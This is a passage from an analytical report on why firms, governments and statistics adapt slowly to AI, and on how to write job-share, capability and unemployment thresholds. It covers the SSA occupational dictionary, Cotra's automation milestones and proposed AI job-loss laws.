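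## Why firms, governments and official statistics adapt slowly

The developers in METR's trials were reluctant to give up AI even for pay, but more than half of US workers did not use generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Job-share thresholds are based on what AI could do, while most statistics measure what people use it for. Very few measure how far firms and governments have reorganised around it.

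### Wide but shallow use

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important O*NET tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did, and then which of those AI regularly helped with. In the last round, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it either for work or outside it.

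AI use was much less widespread at the level of tasks. Over the four rounds, more than half of the workers who did a task used AI for it in only 2.8% of tasks. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents for technical information. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because some people use AI built into other software without noticing. But a worker who says AI "helps" with a task may be handing over very little of it.

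Records of chatbot conversations are a poor substitute for such a survey because whoever classifies them usually can't see the user's occupation. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. A lawyer editing a contract, for example, is drafting a legal document in O*NET's terms. This is a reason for caution about estimates based on such records, including Korinek and colleagues' figure that AI affects 14% of tasks.

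The main US source on firms' AI use is a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Using the new wording, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. The share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

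Most firms are small, which pulls these figures down. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, their figure rose from 18% to 32%. Economists surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries over roughly the same months and got a US figure of 78%, according to @IT's Japanese report *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). They counted any AI technology and drew a different sample, so "the share of firms using AI" is nearly as imprecise as "10% of jobs".

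Far fewer firms have rebuilt their work around AI. Of the adopters in the Census data, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. Of these, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so both figures are likely higher than they would be for small firms in general.

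| What is measured | Share |
|---|---|
| US labour time on digital, unrestricted tasks that AI could speed up, from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs, May 2026 | 45% |
| Tasks for which most of the workers who do them use AI | 2.8% |
| US firms that use AI in at least one function, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% |
| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey that have fully integrated AI | 15% |

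These shares have different denominators, so one can't subtract use from capability to get a gap. Bick and colleagues give a formula that does connect them:

gain in output = Σ (task's share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × productivity gain for those workers)

Suppose report-writing is 10% of all work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and AI lets them produce 50% more. Total output rises by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5%. If everyone who writes reports used AI, it would rise by 5%, even if the AI didn't improve.

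### Costs that come before the gains

Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little at first. A steam engine drove the whole factory through belts and gears, and many owners kept that arrangement and changed only the source of power. The large gains came after they put power wherever the work needed it and laid out the factory around the assembly line. This took about 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave this account in a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compares replacing only the power source to the idea of AI as a drop-in replacement for workers.

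Electrification is a better guide to AI that does parts of jobs, which describes nearly all current use, than to AI that does whole jobs. A factory that replaced its engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved some fuel, but a firm that could replace an employee with AI would save a salary without redesigning anything.

When redesign is necessary, the bills arrive first. Here is an invented firm that reorganises its claims department around AI:

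| Year | Cost of redesign and training | Savings | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | $0 | −$80,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $20,000 | −$120,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 | −$80,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $100,000 | +$20,000 |

A manager who reviews the project after two years will see a failure. Economists call this pattern, in which productivity falls before it rises, a productivity J-curve. It can show up in national statistics too, because statisticians count the hours people spend on redesign as labour but mostly don't count the new way of working as output.

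In the four-country survey, 89% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none. These results are consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and AI being of little use to most firms. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with broader AI integration performed better, which slightly favours the J-curve, but well-run firms may just be quicker to adopt new technology.

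### Knowledge, errors and trust

A firm's most useful knowledge is often unwritten, such as a bookkeeper's understanding that one customer pays late by agreement. Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle such exceptions by doing real work inside organisations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he calls this a speed limit on AI, since the data takes time to collect and few firms want AI to make its mistakes in their work.

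Unwritten knowledge also limits how much firms gain from the parts of a job AI does well. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

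Workers also have to learn to use AI. Bick and colleagues describe workers as adopting AI for a task when the gain exceeds the burden of adopting it, which depends on both the task and the worker. Learning seems to be a large part of that burden, because people with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks than less experienced users do, even among people who do similar work. Yet in a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey covered by MHL News's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, only about one in ten workers at small businesses said they had been offered formal training.

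Firms are cautious partly because of the technology itself. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so someone has to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these cases. When his team measured reliability separately, it had improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply. If he is right, what looks like slow adoption is partly a lack of capability, at least if "could perform" includes performing reliably.

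People use AI much less than its abilities would suggest in work where an error or a leak could lead to a lawsuit. Common exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8% do, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Bick and colleagues. AI use is also lower than predicted for tasks such as prescribing treatment and checking documents for compliance. But special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%) use AI at roughly double the predicted rate. Bick and colleagues suggest that people who can decide how they work find uses that nobody rating their tasks had thought of.

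Customers can refuse AI's work even when it is good. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small businesses reported gaining customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14% were being paid to fix AI's output. The same businesses also lose customers who decide to use AI themselves, so customers' trust in people protects only some jobs.

### When waiting pays

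A firm may also delay because it expects the next model to make today's integration work unnecessary. Suppose connecting AI to a firm's systems costs $100,000 this year and saves $60,000 a year. Next year's model will do most of the connecting itself, which cuts the cost to $30,000. Over the next three years:

start now: 3 × $60,000 − $100,000 = $80,000

wait a year: 2 × $60,000 − $30,000 = $90,000

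In this example, the project would pay for itself today, but the firm does better by waiting because the expected fall in cost ($70,000) is larger than the savings it gives up ($60,000). The same comparison limits how long it should wait. If the cost fell by another 70% the year after, from $30,000 to $9,000, the firm would gain $21,000 by waiting again and lose $60,000, so it should go ahead at $30,000.

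The case for delay is weaker because staff who start now learn skills that carry over to the next model, and because a competitor may not wait. But the incentive to delay is strongest when AI is improving fastest, so rapid progress could itself slow adjustment for a while. The simple model of capability and adjustment left out this effect because it gave each its own rate.

### Why governments take longer

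A firm that waits too long to adapt loses money, and eventually someone notices, but a government agency can apply an outdated rule for decades without that pressure. Changing the rule may take a new law or a formal rulemaking, and lawmakers and officials have many other priorities.

Licensing rules are a simple example. A rule that a person must certify court transcripts stays in force until a legislature or court changes it, however accurate the software becomes. People whose jobs depend on the rule have a strong reason to defend it, while each customer would save only a little without it and so has almost no reason to lobby against it. Defending the rule isn't always selfish, because it also gives clients a person they can sue.

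Official lists of occupations cause a less visible delay. Once agencies write rules that refer to a list, those rules make the list hard to replace.

### The disability dictionary

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose impairments keep them from working. By law, the impairment must rule out a person's past work and any other substantial work that "exists in significant numbers in the national economy", given the person's age, education and experience. It doesn't matter whether the jobs are nearby, whether any are vacant, or whether anyone would hire the applicant. SSA therefore has to take a list of jobs and decide which ones the person could perform, as anyone applying a job-share threshold must do for AI.

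Its main list is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The history below comes largely from the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025). The Department of Labor created the dictionary in 1938 to help place people in jobs. Analysts visited workplaces and described what people did there, eventually covering more than 12,000 occupations. The department last updated the dictionary in 1991, and most of the entries date from 1977. The entry for an administrative clerk mentions typewriters, adding machines and dictation, and includes the phrase "may operate computer terminal".

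The Social Security Administration came to depend on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles after court decisions and a change in the law in the 1960s required it to consider what work existed nationally. In 1978, it issued a set of tables, known as the grids, that combine a person's physical capacity with age, education and experience. Someone aged 55 or over who can do only sedentary work, has limited education and has done only unskilled work counts as disabled, but someone aged 18 to 44 with the same physical limit and work history does not, even if they can't read. The grids assume that about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations exist, a figure from a 1966 publication.

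When no line in the grids fits a case, an official can generally deny the claim by naming three occupations the applicant could still do. In 2022, the finding that an applicant could adjust to other work accounted for 35.8% of initial denials in the insurance programme for workers and 44.2% in the programme for people with low incomes.

Courts grew impatient with some of the occupations officials named, such as nut sorter and addresser. In June 2024, the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop using 114 occupations to deny claims because the jobs existed "in very limited numbers, if at all" (*Social Security Updates Occupations List Used in Disability Evaluation Process*, 2024). The 114 made up less than 1% of the dictionary and included telegrapher and reptile farmer, according to Government Executive (2025). For 13 others, including nut sorter, officials now had to supply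 more evidence.

SSA removed old jobs from its list without adding new ones. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies* (2025) objects that good lawyers will win more and more cases as the list shrinks, although newer data show 5.6 million people in unskilled sedentary jobs. The objection is fair but incomplete, because an outdated list can also hurt applicants. A person who can do only jobs that have disappeared may lose a claim because those jobs are still listed. The Congressional Research Service notes that modern data could raise the number of awards, lower it or leave it about the same.

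A replacement has long been in preparation. The Department of Labor introduced O*NET in 1998, but SSA concluded that O*NET had too little detail about physical demands and nothing about mental ones. In 2012, SSA began working with the Bureau of Labor Statistics on a survey of its own, and had hoped to start using the new system in 2016. By 2024, SSA had committed more than $300 million to the project. The bureau published the full results of the survey's second round in February 2024.

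SSA could not simply switch to the new data, because its rules use the dictionary's categories, including the definition of "sedentary". It needed a new regulation, and it planned one in 2025. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, reported that the draft was also expected to change how age counts. Advocates feared that many older workers would lose benefits. SSA dropped the plan in November 2025, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). The agency's next regulatory agenda, released in July 2026, did not include it, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

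On 28 October 2026, SSA reworded its instructions for deciding whether people can adjust to other work. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026), officials must still judge how far an applicant's limits "erode" the base of sedentary occupations. The article lists no replacement for the dictionary among the changes.

Measurement was easier than agreeing on a rule. SSA had the new data for more than a year before a dispute over who should get benefits led it to abandon the rule. A bill that would have required the agency to use updated job data within a year, and to refresh it every three years, did not become law. SSA has never said how many jobs make a "significant number", so even a perfect list of jobs would leave its threshold undefined.

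### Classifications and their revision

Most federal statistics use the Standard Occupational Classification, which sorts all US work into 867 occupations. The current version dates from 2018, and the two before it from 2010 and 2000. Bick and colleagues still used the 2018 version to sort workers in May 2026. At the average rate Autor and colleagues measured, about 9% of employment would have moved into new job titles in those eight years. The classification's broad categories can absorb these workers, but this can hide the fact that their work is new.

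Statistical agencies are slow to revise their surveys partly because consistent questions let them track change over time. Under the Census Bureau's old question about AI use, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Bureau then broadened the question, which gave it a better measure, but that growth rate can't be extended past the change by comparing the published figures. Cost also slows revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and SSA have extended the current round of their job survey to eight years to save on administration, so the final results won't be available until the early 2030s.

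O*NET changes more often, but even a small revision can have legal consequences. In July 2026, it raised the level of preparation it lists for computer systems analysts from roughly an associate's degree to a bachelor's. The National Law Review's *DOL Raises the Bar for Computer Systems Analysts* reports that US immigration officials had sometimes cited the lower level when they refused visas for such jobs, and that the level also affected the wages employers had to offer. Because O*NET entries can help decide who gets a visa, people have reasons unrelated to accuracy to fight over them.

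### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor see all this as normal. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate improvements in AI methods from the products built on them, early adoption by users, and the adaptation of organisations. They expect adaptation to take decades, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really begun even in software engineering. He points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted their near-extinction, and that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. (Freelance translators have done worse, which fits the idea that work adjusts fastest where clients hire by the project.)

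The use of generative AI, at least, has spread quickly by historical standards. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) studied its early adoption with questions modelled on those the US government had asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. VentureBeat reported in its headline on the study that generative AI had surpassed early use of PCs and the internet. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs then rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026.

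For a time, this growth seemed to have stopped. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that in one survey, use at work had fallen from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025, and that daily use had barely moved in a year. Later figures were higher, so the pause was either brief or due to noisy surveys. But average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work stayed flat between late 2024 and May 2026, which suggests that growth has come more from new users than from heavier use.

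Comparing AI with the personal computer also makes AI's uptake look more impressive than it is, because an office in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while a worker today opens a browser on a computer that is already on the desk. Workers can take up a cheap tool quickly while firms reorganise slowly, so fast uptake doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about the later stage, reorganisation.

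Cotra's objections are more serious because they don't depend on how fast ordinary firms move. One is that AI trained on code, games and simulations might transfer what it learns to messy real-world work, so it wouldn't need years of practice inside each organisation. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer would count against his speed limit, but he and Cotra disagree about whether to expect it.

She also argues that he should ask when AI will first have drastic consequences, not when it will have replaced people in every last job. Full replacement has to wait for the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and courts, but the first drastic consequence could come from the fastest. These include criminals, who don't wait for a licensing board's approval, and AI companies. Cotra worries that these companies will use AI mainly to build better AI, so that its effects on everyone else arrive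 late and all at once.

Narayanan replies that the effects outside AI companies will be gradual whatever happens inside them, because the obstacles are also outside. A new medicine, for example, still needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. But he said he would substantially change his views if AI companies began deferring to AI across broad areas, such as leading teams and moving large sums of money.

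Events since their conversation give Cotra's worry some support. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, while only 2.8% of tasks elsewhere have majority AI use. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic produced its own, but the gap between AI companies and everyone else looks large. This evidence still falls short of what Narayanan asked for, because leading research tasks under human supervision is not the same as running procurement.

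Cotra and Narayanan both accept the moving-target problem. Cotra calls it a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in place. Her example is a proposal to measure AI by the share of live GitHub software issues it solves. The issues left for people would soon be the ones AI can't solve. Narayanan likewise expects job definitions to shift quickly toward what AI can't yet do. Such a quick shift is hard to reconcile with decades of adaptation, unless people change their daily work within months while job titles, departments and laws stay the same.

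### What slow adaptation does to a threshold

When adaptation is slow, jobs that AI could do stay on the list of current jobs, so the share of the list that AI could do rises. The amount of work that people have visibly handed over to AI stays small, so anyone who relies on it to judge whether a job-share threshold has been reached will find out late.

An invented example shows both effects. If AI could do a share c of the original jobs and people have already handed over a share d, the earlier formula for the required share of original jobs rearranges to:

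share of current jobs AI could do = (c − d) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose c is 10% in 2026 and doubles every two years, and people hand over each job either one year or four years after AI becomes able to do it.

| Year | Original jobs AI could do | Handed over, one-year delay | Current jobs AI could do, one-year delay | Handed over, four-year delay | Current jobs AI could do, four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
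| 2026 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| 2028 | 20% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| 2030 | 40% | 28% | 16% | 10% | 33% |
| 2032 | 80% | 57% | 54% | 20% | 75% |

With the longer delay, AI can do 10% of current jobs sooner. But a government that waits until people have handed over 10% of jobs to AI will wait until 2030, when AI could already do 40%. With the one-year delay, it would wait only until 2027, when AI could do about 14%.

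Counting layoffs delays the signal further. The small firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off, and vacancies that never open go unreported. The Census finding that a few percent of firms reported job cuts is therefore weak evidence about how much AI could do.

Slow updates to official statistics also introduce errors into estimates of the share of current jobs AI could perform. Researchers usually take the tasks from O*NET and the occupations from the 2018 classification. The task list may still include tasks that people have stopped doing and omit tasks they have since taken up. The result is a base-year share presented as a current one, and it will tend to overstate how much of today's work AI could do.

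## How to write a threshold that keeps its meaning

People who write a threshold should start with its purpose, because that determines which jobs to count, which workers to compare AI with, and which mistakes matter most.

### Forecasts, safety rules and benefits

A forecast needs to compare AI with workers doing the jobs of a base year with that year's tools, so that the question stays the same until its date arrives. Taking a long time to judge the outcome does little harm, because two people with a bet can wait for better evidence.

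A safety rule has to take effect before the harm occurs, and the share of jobs AI could do is a poor guide to that timing. An AI system that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if it can't do anyone's whole job, while one that can do all payroll work may not pose that danger. The rule should name the dangerous ability and compare what people can do with the system to what they could do with the tools of a fixed earlier year, as some company frameworks already do. If the result is unclear, the company should act as if the system had reached the threshold, because it can lift a precaution later but may not be able to undo the harm.

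A benefits trigger is for people who need help now, so it should usually measure job loss rather than AI capability. A laid-off clerk needs money whether or not AI could do her job. If the trigger does use a job share, it should cover current jobs and compare AI with workers using today's tools, since that is the comparison their employers make. GovAI's policy brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes risks in both directions: overreacting could misallocate resources, and underpreparing could leave workers without support.

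### "AI can do 10% of jobs", written out

Here is an example of how a forecaster might write the threshold in full. Other choices would be just as legitimate.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Systems | Any AI on sale to US firms on 31 December 2030 |
| Unit | A job, meaning one person's position, which counts only if AI could do all of it |
| Weights | Each worker counts once, whatever their hours or pay |
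| Base year | Jobs people held in the US in 2024, with the tasks they did then |
| Quality | Three months of work at least as good as the human's, with no more serious errors |
| Oversight and set-up | At most two hours of checking a week, after at most two weeks of set-up |
| Cost | No more in the first year than the worker's 2024 pay, adjusted for inflation, including set-up, checking and any robot |
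| Legal exclusions | None, so a job can pass even if the law reserves it for a person |
| Human comparison | A typical worker in that job, with the tools of 2024 |
| Judges | Three people who have supervised the job, have no stake in the result and don't know whose work they are grading |
| Sample | 400 jobs, picked at random from all US jobs in 2024, with the test materials kept secret |
| Verdict | Met if the whole 95% range is above 10%, not met if it is all below, otherwise undecided |

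Suppose AI passes in 56 of the 400 jobs, or 14%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 400) = 3.4 percentage points

The range is 10.6% to 17.4%, so AI has met the threshold. The next table changes one part at a time, with invented results for the same AI systems.

| Change | Jobs that pass | Share | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 400 | 14% | 10.6% to 17.4% | Met |
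| No cost limit | 84 of 400 | 21% | 17.0% to 25.0% | Met |
| Jobs reserved by law for people count as failures | 48 of 400 | 12% | 8.8% to 15.2% | Undecided |
| Smaller sample | 14 of 100 | 14% | 7.2% to 20.8% | Undecided |
| Jobs of 2030 | 28 of 400 | 7% | 4.5% to 9.5% | Not met |
| Half an hour of checking a week | 24 of 400 | 6% | 3.7% to 8.3% | Not met |
| Workers use the tools of 2030 | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.3% to 4.7% | Not met |

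A change of unit could matter even more. Measured by working hours, the same systems might score 38%.

This test would be expensive, and some jobs would be hard to judge blind. If each trial cost $20,000, the whole test would cost $8 million. Judges can grade a finished roof without knowing who laid it, but a customer will notice that a home health aide is a robot. Evaluators could save money by running full trials on a few dozen jobs and estimating the rest from task ratings, but they would then have to report a much wider range.

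### Reporting both shares

Using 2030 jobs instead of 2024 jobs halved the share in the example, from 14% to 7%. Publishing both numbers serves forecasters and governments alike, and it also gives readers a rough estimate of how much work people have already handed over. Let c be the base-year share and s the current share. If every job that disappeared was one AI can do, and no new kinds of work appeared, the fraction of original jobs that has gone is:

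d = (c − s) ÷ (1 − s) = (0.14 − 0.07) ÷ (1 − 0.07) = 7.5%

If everyone who lost a job moved into new work that AI can't do, the answer is c − s, or 7%, so the assumption about new work makes little difference here. Sampling error matters more, because with 400 jobs in each sample, the gap between the two shares could be from about 3 to 11 percentage points.

This estimate doesn't depend on employers' explanations for layoffs, and it includes jobs that disappeared when a vacancy went unfilled. It would be wrong if jobs AI can do had declined for some other reason, such as a fall in trade.

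### Cotra's test of removing the humans

Ajeya Cotra's milestones of 2026 do without a list of jobs. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she considers what would happen to a sector's output if people could no longer work in it, and defines three points:

- Adequacy is the first time machines could produce anything in the sector without people.
- Parity is the first time losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans.
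- Supremacy is the first time output would rise if the humans left.

In this invented example, people and AI together always produce 100 units:

| Stage | Output of AI alone | Output of people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Just past adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 31 | 30 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 5 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra points out that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but by 100% without people. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy, although machines can do most of the farm work people did in 1800.

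Her test avoids the moving-target problem because it removes all human work at once, including work invented last year, regardless of how employers divide it into jobs. But it still needs a measure of output, and that measure can go out of date. For AI research, Cotra uses progress on relevant benchmarks, which researchers replace as models approach the top score. The test also needs a time limit, since AI agents might run for two weeks on plans people left behind and then stall.

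Adequacy is hard to observe because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely do it. Cotra thinks AI research would halt within weeks if it were left to today's agents. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might advance the field slightly over several years. To find out, a company would have to give up years of its own progress. It could run a smaller experiment, in which agents carry out one research project with no human help, but that wouldn't show that they could run the whole field.

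Parity is also hard to measure, since it compares two situations that nobody will create on purpose. Supremacy should be easier to see, because firms would gain by removing people. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can at best avoid making the program play worse.

One can set a threshold anywhere between parity and supremacy. Earlier in the year, Cotra had defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, a figure she describes as "pretty arbitrary". She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years if it hasn't already, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. These dates are her judgement, and events are least likely to show whether she was right about adequacy.

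In January 2026, Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence to Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI or came close. That argument had led her to look for clearer milestones. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thought this plausible within 5 to 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. Their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* covered robots' skills, profit incentives and unwritten knowledge, which are better things to argue about than the meaning of "most" in OpenAI's definition.

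Testing whether a sector could run without humans is useful for forecasting whether people could lose control of AI, but it would make a poor trigger for benefits. Most farm workers had to leave the land, yet farming still hasn't reached adequacy, so benefits tied to this test would not have started.

### Milestones, proxies and direct tests

In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, the software engineer Steve Newman set out four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to evaluate, and it should indicate real effects on the economy and society. It should measure the thing people care about, such as practising law, instead of a substitute, such as passing the bar exam. It should also have no "degenerate solutions", which meet the wording but miss the point. Newman's example is a book published in 1984 by a simple program called Racter. The book interested people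 only because a computer had written it.

These criteria conflict. Real work satisfies the second and third, but it changes as AI improves, so Newman calls milestones based on it "self-polluting". He considered testing AI on a frozen set of requests from open-source software projects. He decided this was impractical because the projects' maintainers, who would judge the solutions, can't be kept the same, and because answers might leak into later models' training data. The full specification above has the same weaknesses. Secret test materials and hired judges reduce them, but make the test more expensive and harder for outsiders to check.

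David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested measuring the share of completed requests that AI resolved without human help. This share can rise to 100%, which avoids the problem of a moving target. But it measures adoption, and as Newman notes, it would lag behind what AI can do.

Newman concluded that only two of his own candidates met every criterion: a top score in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. Laundry is the better of the two because it is real work, whereas a Putnam paper contains everything a contestant needs. That same feature makes the bar exam a poor substitute for legal work. Laundry also gets no harder as robots improve, although a robot that can do it may not be able to do much else.

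A commenter in the forum discussion *What would a plausible capabilities timeline look like* suggested listing capabilities instead of jobs, because firms will reorganise jobs around AI. This works best when one ability matters by itself, as in a safety rule. A tester can then check for that ability directly, without having to estimate how many people do related work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists criteria for choosing which abilities to track, including that the risk be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new".

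The main weakness of direct tests is that they cover only the dangers someone has thought of. The share of jobs AI could perform reflects a broader range of abilities, so a rapid rise in that share could be a reason to look for dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for yet. The rise should not be the only trigger for a safeguard.

### Unemployment and the labour share

Thresholds based on economic outcomes avoid most of the difficulties with "could", because statisticians record what happened. Korinek and colleagues calculated that, in their modest-change scenario, AI would raise US unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In their extreme-change scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would fall from 60% to 45%.

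It is useful to track the labour share alongside unemployment because it also reflects lower pay. But it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it is a weak measure of AI capability. If AI took over half of today's office work and everyone affected found an equally good job elsewhere, the labour share might hardly change. It would then still suit a benefits programme, but would badly mislead anyone using it to forecast AI.

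Outcomes also come late. In the model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted effects so far fit either modest change or the very beginning of extreme change, so unemployment figures can't distinguish the two before 2028.

### Triggers in proposed laws

Some proposals link new policies to job losses without saying how large the losses must be. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, proposed payments to Americans that would start if AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He compares the plan to fire insurance, but insurers have to define what counts as a fire. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, released in April 2026, includes support that expands when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but its summary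 doesn't define them.

Three proposals do give numbers. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the tax rate depends on U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. While U-4 is 5% or less, a company would pay the larger of 2% of the value of the tokens its models process (the small units of data in which companies price AI) and 3% of its revenue from AI services. Both rates rise with U-4 above 5%.

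In February, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill under which unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters would trigger "an automatic, whole of government response". The third proposal, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, isn't about AI. Senators introduced it in July 2025 to extend unemployment benefits whenever the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.

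Suppose unemployment starts at 4.2% and rises steadily, either quickly or slowly. For simplicity, assume U-4 equals the ordinary unemployment rate.

| Trigger | Rise of 0.5 points a quarter | Rise of 0.1 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 points above the past year's low | 3 months | Never |
| Above 5% | 6 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | 12 months | 3 years 9 months |

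The trigger that is met first in a sudden shock is never met in the slow rise, because unemployment there goes up by only 0.4 points in any 12 months. If AI displaces people gradually, a fixed unemployment level works better as a trigger. A law could include both triggers and act when either is met.

All three triggers would miss some kinds of job loss. In Senate testimony, the economist Palagashvili described two studies that found signs of weaker hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, but no broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. A trigger based on benefit claims could miss even more. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment.

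False alarms are also likely, since any recession raises unemployment. This hardly matters for the 2025 bill, because people who lose their jobs to an oil shock need benefits too. It matters more for Casar's tax, which would rise for AI companies even if they had nothing to do with the recession. In an interview excerpted on the TaxProf Blog, Casar said the tax "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss", but the formula doesn't depend on what caused the losses.

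The tax's lowest rate applies however low unemployment is, so every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue would bring in at least $3 billion. One supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, argues that the tax will raise little money if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of jobs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). She is only partly right, because companies might sell less AI in that case but would still pay at least the lowest rate on their taxable AI revenue.

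Some proposals try to prevent false alarms by requiring proof that AI caused a job loss. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI an extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The employer is usually best placed to know the cause but may have reasons to hide it. A firm could attribute AI layoffs to weak sales to avoid bad publicity, or attribute layoffs caused by weak sales to AI to look modern.

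Governments would get much of their evidence from such employers. In January 2025, New York's governor directed officials to add an AI checkbox to the state's layoff notices, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a proposed federal law that would require a good-faith estimate of the percentage of layoffs due to AI. But if a firm merges two teams after buying an AI system and losing a customer, even an honest manager may not know what percentage to report. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

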